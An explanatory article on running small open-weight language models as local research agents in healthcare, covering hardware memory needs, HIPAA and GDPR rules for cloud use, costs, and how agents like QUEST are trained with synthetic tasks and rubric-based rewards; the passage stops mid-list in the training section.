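# Small language models as local agents in healthcare and other privacy-sensitive fields

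## What is a small local agent?

A small local agent is a small language model that runs on a computer its user controls and works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a patient database. Language models are programs that produce text a piece at a time. Most people use the largest ones over the internet, sending their questions to a company's servers. A small model can run on a laptop or a hospital's own server, and the text it works on can stay there. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) suggest using such agents in biomedical research and legal analysis, where privacy is especially important. Their QUEST family of research agents, developed mainly at Ohio State University, includes a model with two billion parameters that performed about as well as some proprietary agents from 2025 on fact-finding tests but much worse on writing reports.

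The "2B" means two billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that together determine what text a model produces. Researchers do not agree on how many parameters a small model can have. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) sets the limit at about 12 billion and sometimes raises it to 20 billion, while *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) calls a model with 31 billion small. From here on, "small" means about two to nine billion parameters, a size that one ordinary computer can run.

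Running a model locally also requires open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters. Google DeepMind publishes its Gemma 4 models this way under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, released its K2 Horizon models with their training data and code, so outsiders can also inspect what went into them.

### One question, from query to cited answer

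A language model on its own can only produce text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it instructions and a list of tools, checks its output for requests to use them, carries out those requests and adds the results to the model's input. The model then produces its next step from all the text so far, and this loop makes it an agent.

Suppose a kidney specialist asks whether apixaban, a blood thinner, causes less major bleeding than warfarin, an older one, in dialysis patients with an irregular heartbeat. The model first outputs a search request with the keywords "apixaban", "warfarin", "dialysis", "bleeding" and "trial". The scaffold runs the search and returns ten titles with short extracts. The model then outputs a request to open two of them. One is a study of insurance records in which patients on apixaban bled less. The other is a randomised trial that ended before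 it had enough patients to give a clear answer. The model searches again for other trials and for any later analysis that pools them. When further searches turn up nothing new, it writes a few sentences for the specialist, with a link for each claim and a note that the trial evidence is limited.

InternScience, a group at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, recommends much the same routine in the standing instructions for Agents-A1-4B, its 4B search agent. The model should answer easy questions without searching. For others, it should start with a focused query, make it more specific if the results fall short, and stop once it has enough information. The search tool in those instructions is an online service, so queries leave the machine even when the model runs locally.

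Each step an agent takes builds on the last, and small models have tended to do poorly on tasks with several steps. In *TinyLLM*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested several small models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which measures whether a model writes correct tool requests. On prepared examples that did not involve running the request, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 83% with 4B parameters and 80% with 1.7B. When the test required several turns, the scores fell to 35% and 17%, and a 0.6B version scored about 1%. These models are now at least a generation old, so the scores are out of date, but they show why a model that can make one good tool request may still be a poor agent.

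Everything the agent has seen must also fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Developers measure it in tokens, pieces of text that are often a little shorter than a word. Gemma 4's two smallest models have a window of 128,000 tokens. Thirty web pages of 4,000 tokens each would nearly fill it, and Xie and colleagues observe that an agent's hold on what matters weakens as raw search results pile up. Other open agents cap the number of turns or rely on a very large window. QUEST instead passes the history to a second model, a "condenser", whenever use of the window crosses a threshold. The condenser sorts what the agent has found into three lists:

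- trusted facts, which the agent has already checked against a source
- untrusted claims, which other sources contradict
- uncertain claims, each with a page to visit or a query to run again

The agent then continues in a new context window that contains only these lists. In the dialysis example, the trusted facts might include the trial's bleeding rate, while a dosing claim from a conference summary might be listed as still needing a check. Xie and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a proprietary OpenAI model, as the condenser. A hospital that wanted to run the whole loop on its own machines would have to replace it with a local model.

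### How much memory it takes

While a model runs, the computer has to keep all of its parameters in memory. Developers usually publish them at 16 bits each, which is two bytes, so the sum is short:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A 9B model at 16 bits per parameter needs 9 × 16 ÷ 8 = 18 GB. Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, reduces that to 4.5 GB at 4 bits.

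| Parameters stored | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Ordinary machine for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 4 GB | 2 GB | 1 GB | Recent phone |
| 4B | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB | High-end phone or most laptops |
| 9B | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB | Laptop with 16 GB |

Quantizing a model to four bits can reduce its quality, because four bits can represent only sixteen values and each parameter has to be rounded to a coarse scale. Google reduces the damage by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model learns to compensate, and reports results nearly identical to the 16-bit originals. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), from the compression company PrismML, describes a 27B model at roughly one bit per parameter. It takes 3.9 GB, compared with 18 GB for an ordinary 4-bit build, and fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. Both companies are reporting on their own models, so a clinic would want to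 test the compressed version it plans to run.

The table covers only the parameters. The model also needs working memory. For every token in the window, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Sharma and Mehta treat this store as the main constraint on serving small agents. Its size is the number of tokens, times the number of layers, times the combined length of the two lists, times the bytes per number, so it grows in proportion to the length of the text. The University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* gives figures for the generation before Gemma 4. At 4 bits, the 4B model's parameters take 2.4 GB. A context of 4,000 tokens adds 0.4 GB, 32,000 tokens add 2.9 GB, and 128,000 add 11.6 GB, which brings the total to 14 GB.

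Those figures assume the software also compresses the working memory to 4 bits. Sharma and Mehta advise keeping it at 16 bits for speed, and by Virginia's numbers the 4B model would then need about 47 GB for the full 128,000 tokens. A research agent that reads many documents can therefore run out of memory on a machine that easily holds its parameters. In newer designs, the working memory grows more slowly as the context gets longer. In LFM3-1.7B, a small model from the American company Liquid AI, only 6 of the 24 layers look back over the whole context.

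Phones can run the 2B and 4B models if the maker has prepared them in a compact format. Google lists 1.1 GB for its smallest Gemma 4 in such a format and 2.5 GB for the next size up. MBZUAI describes even its 7B model as small enough for a phone, though at 4 bits it would be bigger than the model PrismML fitted onto the iPhone. A laptop is a safer choice for a 9B model. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*, reports that Google aims its 12B Gemma 4 at laptops with at least 16 GB of memory. That model takes 6.7 GB at 4 bits, so a 9B model would fit with room for a moderate context. At 16 bits, a 9B model needs a workstation with a 24 GB graphics card, and a long context still would not fit.

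Research teams often use "local" to describe larger computing setups. The experiments in *CORE* (2026), a study of search methods for research agents, ran open models locally on hardware that included sixteen data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each.

### Why size labels mislead

In an ordinary, "dense" model, every parameter helps to produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 128 experts and uses 8 for each token, plus one that is always on. "A4B" means that about four billion of its 25.2 billion parameters are active at a time, so it runs almost as fast as a 4B model. It needs more memory than a 4B model, though, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be in memory. Google puts the memory requirement at 14.4 GB at 4-bit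 precision.

The same caution applies to Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent that often appears beside the small ones and that Xie and colleagues used as QUEST's teacher. Its full name ends in "30B-A3B". According to *CORE*, it activates 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token, but storing all of them takes 61 GB at 16 bits or about 15 GB at 4. Liquid AI markets this design as a good tradeoff for laptops. Its *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) reports 184 tokens a second on an Apple M5 Max chip for a model that stores 24 billion parameters and activates 2 billion. The company's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026) reports 220 tokens a second on the same chip for a dense model about a ninth of the size.

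Storing more parameters improves a model's ability, even when the work per token stays about the same. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and Gemma 4 E4B, which does a similar amount of work per token. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the mixture-of-experts model scored 82% and E4B scored 59%. On Tau2, which tests tool use over the course of a conversation, they scored 68% and 42%. The two models need very different amounts of memory, even if a chart lists both as "4B".

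E4B's name also understates its size. The "E" stands for "effective" parameters, of which it has 4.5 billion, but it stores 8 billion. The difference comes from large tables that give each layer its own small entry for every token in the vocabulary. Looking up these entries takes little compute, but the tables still take up space. E2B likewise has 2.3 billion effective parameters and stores 5.1 billion. The gap is smaller for K2 Horizon 7B. vLLM's *K2 Horizon 7B*, a guide to running the model, lists 9 billion stored parameters, including the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers).

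A model's name can also mislead people about who made it. The hosting site Hugging Face carries a "Qwen3.8-9B", which sounds like Alibaba's latest small release, but a third party, Empero, developed it.

### The models available in December 2026

Alibaba's small models are still the Qwen3.5 series from early 2026, which comes in 2B, 4B and 9B versions. Google's E2B and E4B followed in April. Several newer families now lead at the smallest sizes. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a Progress Index. In its *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, K2 Horizon 3.7B, which MBZUAI released in September, comes first with 242. MiniCPM5-2B, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, scores 221, and LFM3-1.7B, from October, scores 216. Qwen3.5 2B scores 177.

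| Model | Developer | Parameters | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | MBZUAI | 3.7B | 524,000 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | MBZUAI | 7B, or 9B with embeddings | 524,000 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Alibaba | 2.3B | 262,000 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Alibaba | 4.7B | 262,000 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Alibaba | 9.7B | not listed |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Google DeepMind | 2.3B effective, 5.1B stored | 128,000 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Google DeepMind | 4.5B effective, 8B stored | 128,000 |
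| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI | 1.7B | 256,000 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | OpenBMB | 2.6B | 131,000 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | IBM | 3B | 131,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | NVIDIA | 4B | 262,000 |

These are general-purpose models. Research agents such as QUEST and Agents-A1-4B add training in search, and Google's MedGemma 2 adds training in medicine.

Among somewhat larger models, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gives K2 Horizon 7B a score of 263. Gemma 4 31B, which is more than four times as large going by the model names, scores 254, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scores much higher, at 303.

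### Match what, on which tasks?

Small models can do well on some tasks and poorly on others, which a single index doesn't show. *Introducing LFM3* (Liquid AI, 2026) compares the company's 1.7B model with Qwen3.5 9B. LFM3 scored 41 to Qwen's 15 on AutomationBench, a test of long tasks in business software, but 63 to Qwen's 80 on GPQA Diamond. The AutomationBench result may overstate LFM3's advantage, since Liquid AI chose the tests and had trained its model for agent work. The GPQA Diamond result is easier to believe because a model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts. Search makes up for some of that. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, tools raised LFM3's score from 7% to 14%, while Qwen3.5 9B's rose only from 16% to 17.5%.

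Xie and colleagues divide research agents' tasks into objective and open-ended ones. An objective task has an answer that outside evidence can confirm. Their example asks for the architect of the house where the author of *The Catcher in the Rye* lived for decades. Finding the name takes several searches, but it is either right or wrong. An open-ended task, such as a report on how to manage blood thinners in dialysis patients, could have many good answers, so a judge, often another language model, has to score coverage, clarity and insight against a list of criteria, or rubric. Both kinds of task also require citations that support the claims.

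The specialist's question about bleeding falls between the two. A reader can check each trial result in the answer, but has to judge whether a halted trial and a large records study are weighed sensibly against each other. A claim that a 2B model "matches" a large one therefore means little unless it includes the large model's name and date and the kind of task used to compare them.

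## Why would a hospital run the model itself?

Researchers most often cite privacy, and some write as though the law required hospitals to run models locally. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) adapted small models to extract structured facts from dental notes. They write in the abstract that this work "must run locally" because the notes contain protected health information, meaning health data that can be tied to a person. Later they write, more precisely, that sending notes to an outside cloud depends on institutional review, contracts and regulatory compliance.

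US and EU law generally allow hospitals to process patient data in the cloud if they meet certain conditions. Some hospitals work under stricter rules. The University Hospital of Lausanne in Switzerland, for example, could not use outside services for patient data when its researchers ran the tests in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026). Most other hospitals have to decide whether meeting the legal conditions is harder than running a model themselves.

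### What US law requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, to the clearinghouses that handle their claims and to healthcare providers that bill electronically. An outside company that creates, receives, stores or transmits protected health information for one of them becomes a "business associate", with legal duties of its own. *Cloud Computing*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), allows a hospital to use any type of cloud service on two main conditions. The hospital must sign a business associate agreement with the provider, and must analyse and manage the risks to the data.

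The agreement sets out what the provider may do with the data. It must also oblige the provider to:

- protect the data as HIPAA's Security Rule requires
- report security incidents to the hospital
- help the hospital respond when patients ask to see or correct their records
- return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if that is feasible

Hospitals can use HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* to draft an agreement with a vendor that will handle patient data. Skipping the agreement breaks the law. HHS reached a settlement with Oregon Health & Science University, which had stored data on more than 3,000 people with a cloud company without signing an agreement. A doctor who pastes a discharge letter into a consumer chatbot could put a hospital in a similar position.

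HIPAA does not require some protections that a hospital might expect. A hospital that wants the right to audit its cloud provider has to negotiate for it. HIPAA also allows storage abroad, although HHS expects the hospital to include the added risk in its analysis. HHS does not certify products, so "HIPAA-compliant" on a vendor's website is the vendor's own description.

When a hospital runs an open-weight model locally, no outside party receives its data, so the model's developer does not become a business associate. The hospital must still do a risk analysis covering all the electronic health data it holds, and limit how much of a record staff may use for a task. It also carries the liability alone, whereas a cloud provider would answer directly to regulators for its own failures.

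HIPAA's rules are still changing, so a hospital that buys a server or signs a cloud contract now may have to change its security arrangements later. In November 2026 HHS issued a revised Privacy Rule, which Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, describes as supporting care coordination and strengthening patients' rights to their data. A planned overhaul of the Security Rule could matter more for AI systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), reports that HHS has moved its target date for the overhaul from May 2026 to July 2027, and suspects that only some of the proposals will survive. One proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The EHR Association, in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), objects that this would force hospitals to guess what compliance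 means.

### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from a stricter position (European Union, 2016). Article 9 prohibits processing health data, with some exceptions. One covers diagnosis and treatment, provided that those responsible for the data have a duty of secrecy. These rules apply equally to a model on a hospital's own laptop and one in the cloud. Member states may add their own conditions for health data, so a hospital also has to check national law.

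If an outside company processes the data, Article 28 of GDPR requires a written contract. Much of it resembles a business associate agreement. The company must follow the hospital's documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, and delete or return it when the service ends. Unlike HIPAA, GDPR also requires the company to allow audits. The company may not bring in another processor without the hospital's written authorisation, which matters because an AI vendor often rents its model from one company and its servers from another. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021) provides standard clauses that hospitals can use.

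Under GDPR, a processor that goes beyond its instructions and decides for itself what to use the data for counts as a controller, the party with the main legal responsibility. An AI company that trained its next model on a hospital's notes without permission would probably count as a controller and need its own legal basis for using them.

Before processing health data on a large scale, a hospital must carry out a data protection impact assessment. The assessment describes the planned processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains after the hospital's planned safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority, which has up to eight weeks to give advice and can extend that by six weeks. A hospital that runs a large system locally needs the assessment too, but should have fewer risks to describe.

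Sending data outside the EU requires a further legal basis. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Without one, the hospital needs safeguards such as approved contract clauses, and patients must have enforceable rights and legal remedies. GDPR also allows transfers in particular situations, such as with a patient's explicit consent, but relying on consent from every patient would be an unreliable basis for a system in daily use.

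The Commission adopted an adequacy decision for the United States in July 2023, covering companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's top court had struck down two earlier arrangements, but Wery (2025) reports in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* that the EU's General Court upheld this one in September 2025. The US Supreme Court then ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* against the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the framework. The ruling matters because GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether a country has independent supervisory authorities.

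The privacy group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the Supreme Court's ruling has major implications for these transfers. Its founder, Max Schrems, announced a new lawsuit in July, according to Rath (2026) in *Datentransfers in die USA*. But EU and US officials expressed confidence in the Data Privacy Framework at a conference in November, according to Duball (2026) in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. The framework is still in force, but a European hospital that depends on it needs a fallback. A local model would avoid the problem, and so might a European cloud company that keeps the data in the EU.

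### Reasons besides privacy

A local model also keeps working when the internet connection fails, which could matter to a rural clinic or to a hospital that has disconnected its network during a cyberattack. This helps with work on the hospital's own records, such as summarising a chart. An agent that looks for new trials still needs the connection, unless the hospital keeps its own copy of the literature. Local servers can fail too, and a hospital with only one has no backup.

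Running the model itself also lets a hospital keep the version it has tested on its own notes. Cloud providers retire old versions, and the hospital then has to test the replacement. Downloaded parameters don't change, but they also contain no information about drugs approved after the model was trained. The hospital still has to retest the model when it updates the software that runs it or compresses the model differently, because either change can alter the output.

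Downloading a model also gives the hospital some independence from its supplier. A company can raise the price of an online model or withdraw it, but it cannot take back a model the hospital has already downloaded under a permissive licence. The hospital does not need its own hardware to get this independence, though, because it comes from the open weights. Many cloud companies rent out the same open models, so a hospital could use one in the cloud and later move it to another company or its own server.

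*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, adds that small models are easy to adapt. Further training takes only a few hours on a graphics processor, so an institution could teach a model its own note formats. The institution would still need people who know how to prepare the training examples and check the result.

### Whom must the hospital trust in the cloud?

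Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sign business associate agreements that cover many of their AI services. The hospital's software encrypts the patient's text and sends it to the provider, whose server decrypts it, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. The text is readable in the server's memory while the model is working, and the provider may keep a copy for a time to check for misuse. The hospital therefore has to trust the provider's security, and trust its staff and subcontractors to honour the contract. In return, it can use models much more capable than any that run on a laptop. It should check whether the agreement covers every feature it plans to use, including any built-in web search.

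A private cloud serves only one organisation. The hospital might own it, or it might rent machines that no other customer uses and install an open-weight model on them. If the hospital rents, the model's developer never sees the data, but the cloud company still controls the hardware. The company remains a business associate, and the hospital has to trust it not to look at the data.

Confidential computing is meant to reduce that remaining trust. It uses processors that keep a program's memory encrypted with a key that stays inside the chip, so the cloud company's administrators should see only scrambled data. A request works roughly like this:

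1. The cloud company starts a protected virtual machine with the model inside.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker.
3. The hospital's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects, a step called attestation.
4. If they match, the hospital's computer opens an encrypted connection into the protected machine and sends the text.
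5. The model processes the text there and sends back an encrypted answer.

Large models run on graphics processors, so those need the same protection. NVIDIA has offered it in its data-centre chips since the H100 generation.

The hospital then has to trust the chip makers and whoever wrote the software. A fingerprint shows which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program doesn't save a copy of the text. People with physical access to the server are also a danger. In 2025, academic researchers bypassed the protections in Intel and AMD chips by attaching cheap equipment to the server's memory.

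Confidential computing probably wouldn't remove the need for a contract under US law, because HHS treats a provider as a business associate even if it handles only encrypted data and has no key. HHS reasons that encryption keeps unauthorised people from reading data but does not stop malware from corrupting it or ensure that it is available in an emergency. However, if stolen data meets HHS's encryption standard and the key is safe, the provider does not have to report the incident as a breach.

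### What running a model costs

The hardware for a small model can be modest. The Lausanne team used three 24 GB graphics cards of a type about ten years old. Unlike newer cards, these could not handle the 16-bit format some of the models came in, so the team had to store those models' parameters at 32 bits. A 24B model then takes 24 × 32 ÷ 8 = 96 GB, more than the 72 GB on the three cards, so the rest had to go into the server's slower main memory.

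The NVIDIA paper estimates that running a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion. The researchers say a hospital might not see that saving, because its server may stand idle all night while a cloud company can keep its processors busy with requests from many customers. They add that estimates of running costs often leave out setup and skilled staff, and they describe the wider cost question as unsettled and highly dependent on the case.

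Staff time is likely to be the largest cost. The operating system and the software that runs the model need security updates. Ollama and vLLM, two popular programs for running open models, have had flaws that could let an attacker run code on the server. Staff also have to manage access, watch for failures and keep logs. Clinicians have to test the model on local cases before anyone relies on it, and again after significant changes. A cloud provider takes over much of the patching, but the hospital still has to do the clinical testing and a legal review.

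A made-up example shows how much staff time matters. Suppose a server costs $10,000, lasts four years and uses $700 of electricity a year, and an engineer who costs $160,000 a year spends a quarter of their time on it. The yearly cost is $2,500 + $700 + $40,000 = $43,200. If a cloud service charged 5 cents per task, the hospital would break even at 864,000 tasks a year, or about 2,400 a day. If the server took only 2% of the engineer's time, the yearly cost would fall to $6,400 and the break-even point to about 350 tasks a day.

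Falling cloud prices raise the break-even point. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A drop that size in the cloud price would raise the break-even point to about 31,000 tasks a day in the example with the larger staff bill.

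Small open models are improving along with cloud models, and a hospital can download a better one for the server it already has. Cloud bills can also rise while prices fall, because agents use more text as they take on longer tasks. A local server's cost is easier to predict, which may help a hospital with a fixed budget. Still, I expect renting to be cheaper for most hospitals with moderate use, unless they already have a suitable server and people to look after it.

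### How large a model can a hospital host?

The memory a model needs depends on how many people use it at once as well as on its size. Everyone on a server can share one copy of the parameters, but each conversation needs its own working memory. If twenty clinicians each gave the 4B Gemma 3 a context of 32,000 tokens at once, those contexts would take 58 GB by the University of Virginia's figures, compared with 2.4 GB for the parameters.

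The largest open models are far bigger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. The table gives only the memory needed to hold the parameters, and its last column is a rough judgement.

| Model size | Memory at 4 bits | Memory at 16 bits | Who could probably host it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B to 9B | 1 to 4.5 GB | 4 to 18 GB | Most hospitals and many clinics |
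| 30B | 15 GB | 60 GB | Hospitals with a good graphics server and staff to run it |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 2,000 GB | A few large medical centres |

Chuang and colleagues also treat models below about 30B as small enough to run locally without large-scale infrastructure. The Lausanne team writes that medical studies usually test models that most healthcare institutions cannot host, often above 70B. A small clinic will therefore usually have to choose between running a 2B to 9B model itself and using a much larger one under contract, unless it combines the two.

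## How is a small model trained to do research?

A general-purpose small model is a poor research agent until it is trained for the job. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), Qu, Li and colleagues gave a 4B model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series a search engine and a page reader. It correctly answered 28% of the questions in GAIA, a test that requires searching and reasoning. After further training, it answered 71% correctly.

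That training took two forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Both need many research tasks with answers that a computer can check. People write such tasks slowly, so Xie and colleagues had larger models write the tasks for QUEST.

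### Inventing the tasks

For objective tasks, the process runs backwards, from the evidence to the question:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a proprietary model from Anthropic, takes keywords that were trending on Google, searches the web and collects facts.
2. It turns the facts into conditions that an answer must meet and arranges them in a tree.
3. GPT-5.2 repairs faulty trees, and Claude throws out those that are still inconsistent.
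4. Claude writes a question from the tree.
5. GPT-5 writes a program that scores any answer against the tree.

Claude has already found the supporting facts, so each question should have at least one answer on the web. The instructions rule out questions that would take endless checking, such as how many US airports accept a digital ID.

Xie and colleagues kept 5,934 of 17,000 objective tasks and 2,227 of 3,000 open-ended ones. Annotators then checked 100 tasks of each kind from the final SFT data, and at least 96% passed on every criterion. The programs' judgments differed from human ones in two of the 110 cases compared, and both times the program had accepted a wrong answer.

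Tasks generated from popular searches teach general web research. The team released its data and scripts, so a hospital that wanted an agent for clinical literature could start the same process from medical topics. It would have to pay for the large models that write the tasks.

### Scoring an answer with a rubric tree

The rubric tree design comes from *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of web-search agents with human-written tasks. Each leaf of the tree is one condition, which the scoring program marks 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Each branch combines the scores below it, and the root holds the score for the whole answer.

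Two kinds of labels determine how the scores combine. If a *critical* node fails, its parent scores zero, while a failed *non-critical* node only lowers its parent's average. The program checks each child of a *parallel* branch separately, but in a *sequential* branch, one failure also fails every later child.

Here is a made-up example. An agent has to find three randomised trials of blood thinners in dialysis patients and give each trial's size and rate of major bleeding, with a link. The tree has one non-critical branch per trial, and each branch has three critical leaves. Suppose the agent gets one bleeding rate wrong:

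| Branch | Size correct | Bleeding rate correct | Link leads to the trial | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trial B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trial C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The root score is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67. Under a simple right-or-wrong check, the answer would have scored 0, the same as an answer with no trials in it.

Some of QUEST's real trees are that strict. One question asks for the two US listeria outbreaks of 2024 that killed people, the company and number of deaths in each case, and which outbreak was deadlier. Every node in its tree is critical, so one wrong number makes the whole score zero. The program checks which outbreak was deadlier only if the answer has identified both.

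Reports need a different kind of scoring. Their trees always start with the same four branches: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. Claude adds criteria for the particular question and sets the weights. Insight got the largest weight for a question about Apple's plans for a folding phone, and comprehensiveness got the largest for a beginner's guide to an investment index. Claude also writes a reference report, and a judge model scores both reports on every criterion. The final score is

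score = new report ÷ (new report + reference report)

If the new report's weighted score is 0.72 and the reference's is 0.78, the result is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.78) = 0.48. A result above 0.5 means the new report scored higher than the reference.

Xie and colleagues arrived at this formula after two others failed. When the judge scored reports without a reference, about half got nearly full marks. When the judge could only declare a win, a tie or a loss against a stronger model's report, nearly every report lost. With either method, the model could not learn which of its reports were better.

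### Copying a larger model's successes

The worked examples for SFT come from QUEST's teacher, Tongyi DeepResearch, which attempts each task five times. The pipeline keeps an attempt at an objective task only if it scores a perfect 1, so it would discard the blood-thinner answer above. For reports the threshold is 0.475, which allows a report to be slightly worse than the reference.

When an attempt at an objective task falls short, the pipeline adds the detailed scores to the prompt as a hint and lets the teacher try again, up to three times. The 864 tasks the teacher never solved went into the RL stage. The rest, together with most of the open-ended tasks, gave 23,920 successful attempts at 7,028 tasks.

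The record of an attempt, with its reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer, is a trajectory. Some of QUEST's trajectories exceed 200,000 tokens, which is too long to train on in one piece without a great deal of memory. Xie and colleagues therefore cut each one into sessions. The cuts fall where the condenser compressed the agent's history into its summary, the Context State, which happened whenever the context reached about 16,000 tokens. An attempt that fills the context twice gives three sessions:

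- from the question to the first compression
- from the first summary to the second compression
- from the second summary to the final answer

The 23,920 trajectories became 51,764 sessions. Each session resembles what the agent will see in use, a summary followed by new searches, so the model practises continuing from a summary. The training examples stop at 100 turns, but QUEST has run for more than 200.

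Short sessions also suit modest hardware. The 4B Gemma 3 would need about 1.5 GB of working memory for a 16,000-token context, according to the University of Virginia's figures.

### What the Context State contains

The Context State is a structured text record with fixed fields. It lists every search the agent has run and why, and every page it has opened, with a note on what the page confirmed. The rest of the record holds the three lists of trusted, untrusted and uncertain claims, with sources and a reason for each entry. For the kidney specialist's question about apixaban and warfarin, part of the record might look like this:

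| List | Claim | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The randomised trial stopped before it had enough patients | The trial's published report states it | None |
| Untrusted | No randomised trial has compared the two drugs in dialysis patients | The trial report contradicts it | None |
| Uncertain | A later analysis pools several trials | Only a search extract mentions it | Open that page |

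Once the agent opens the page, the condenser moves the last claim to one of the other lists. Under its instructions, the agent may repeat a recorded search or visit only if the record contains too little information to answer the question.

Other agents make room by deleting the whole history or keeping only the last few turns. Xie and colleagues argue that either method makes an agent look up facts it has already checked. Their own method lets the agent use trusted claims without checking them again, so a mistake on the trusted list can go straight into the answer. If a claim is on both the trusted list and another list, the rules keep the trusted copy. A clinician should therefore open the links behind an answer's main claims, even if the answer sounds confident.

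The largest QUEST model also learned to write these records itself. Before supervised fine-tuning, it went through mid-training on about 309,000 examples of compressing a history into a Context State and about a million examples of picking the relevant facts out of a web page. The small versions skipped mid-training, so a hospital can't assume that one of them would condense its own history well.

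### The reward formula

In the RL stage, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt earns a reward R:

R = 0.75 × s_rubric + 0.25 × s_fact × s_rubric

Here s_rubric is the score from the rubric tree, and s_fact is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported and unsupported claims. GPT-5-mini compares each cited claim with the page it links to and labels the claim supported, unsupported or unknown.

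Suppose the blood-thinner answer, with its rubric score of 0.67, cites ten claims. Six are supported, two are unsupported, and two link to pages that won't open. Then s_fact is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and

R = 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625 (keeping two-thirds unrounded)

The same answer would get 0.67 with perfect citations and 0.50 with none. An answer that fails the task completely gets 0, however well it cites its sources, because s_rubric multiplies both terms. For reports, the formula first converts the score against the reference into steps. A score of 0.5 or more counts as 1, the 0.48 from the earlier example counts as 0.75, and anything below 0.425 counts as 0.

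The formula gives much more weight to correctness than to citations. An answer that meets every other condition but has no citations can still score 0.75, more than the blood-thinner answer could score with perfect citations. Links that won't open don't lower the score, because the citation score leaves them out. A hospital training its own agent might want a stricter rule on both points, since clinicians have to be able to check each claim.

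Xie and colleagues trained only the larger QUEST models with this reward. To compare sizes, they trained the 2B, 4B and 9B versions with SFT alone, on the same data as the 35B model. The small models' results therefore show what imitation can do, but not how much RL would add. Three other teams tried RL in 2026, all starting from the same Qwen3 4B model, so the differences between their agents come mostly from the training.

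### Noisy examples

A small model has fewer parameters to spare, so new skills can overwrite old ones. In *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), Chen, Cong and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made their 4B model better at research tasks but worse at understanding long texts and following complicated instructions. This catastrophic forgetting also limited further progress on the research tasks, because an agent needs those general skills to make sense of what its tools return.

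Their remedy was to fuse the original model with the fine-tuned one, combining their parameters with a method called DELLA. In effect, a setting of 0.9 moves each parameter most of the way from its original value to its fine-tuned one, so a parameter that was 0.50 before SFT and 0.70 after it would end up at about 0.68. RL then started from the fused model. The team's main results include the fused model but not the fine-tuned one before fusion, so they don't show how much fusion helped.

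Another approach is to clean the examples. In *DR-Venus* (2026), Dai, Deng and colleagues, a team at Ant Group, started with 10,001 trajectories that the developers of REDSearcher, a 30B research agent, had published. The cleaning had four steps:

- They converted every trajectory to the format that their own agent would use.
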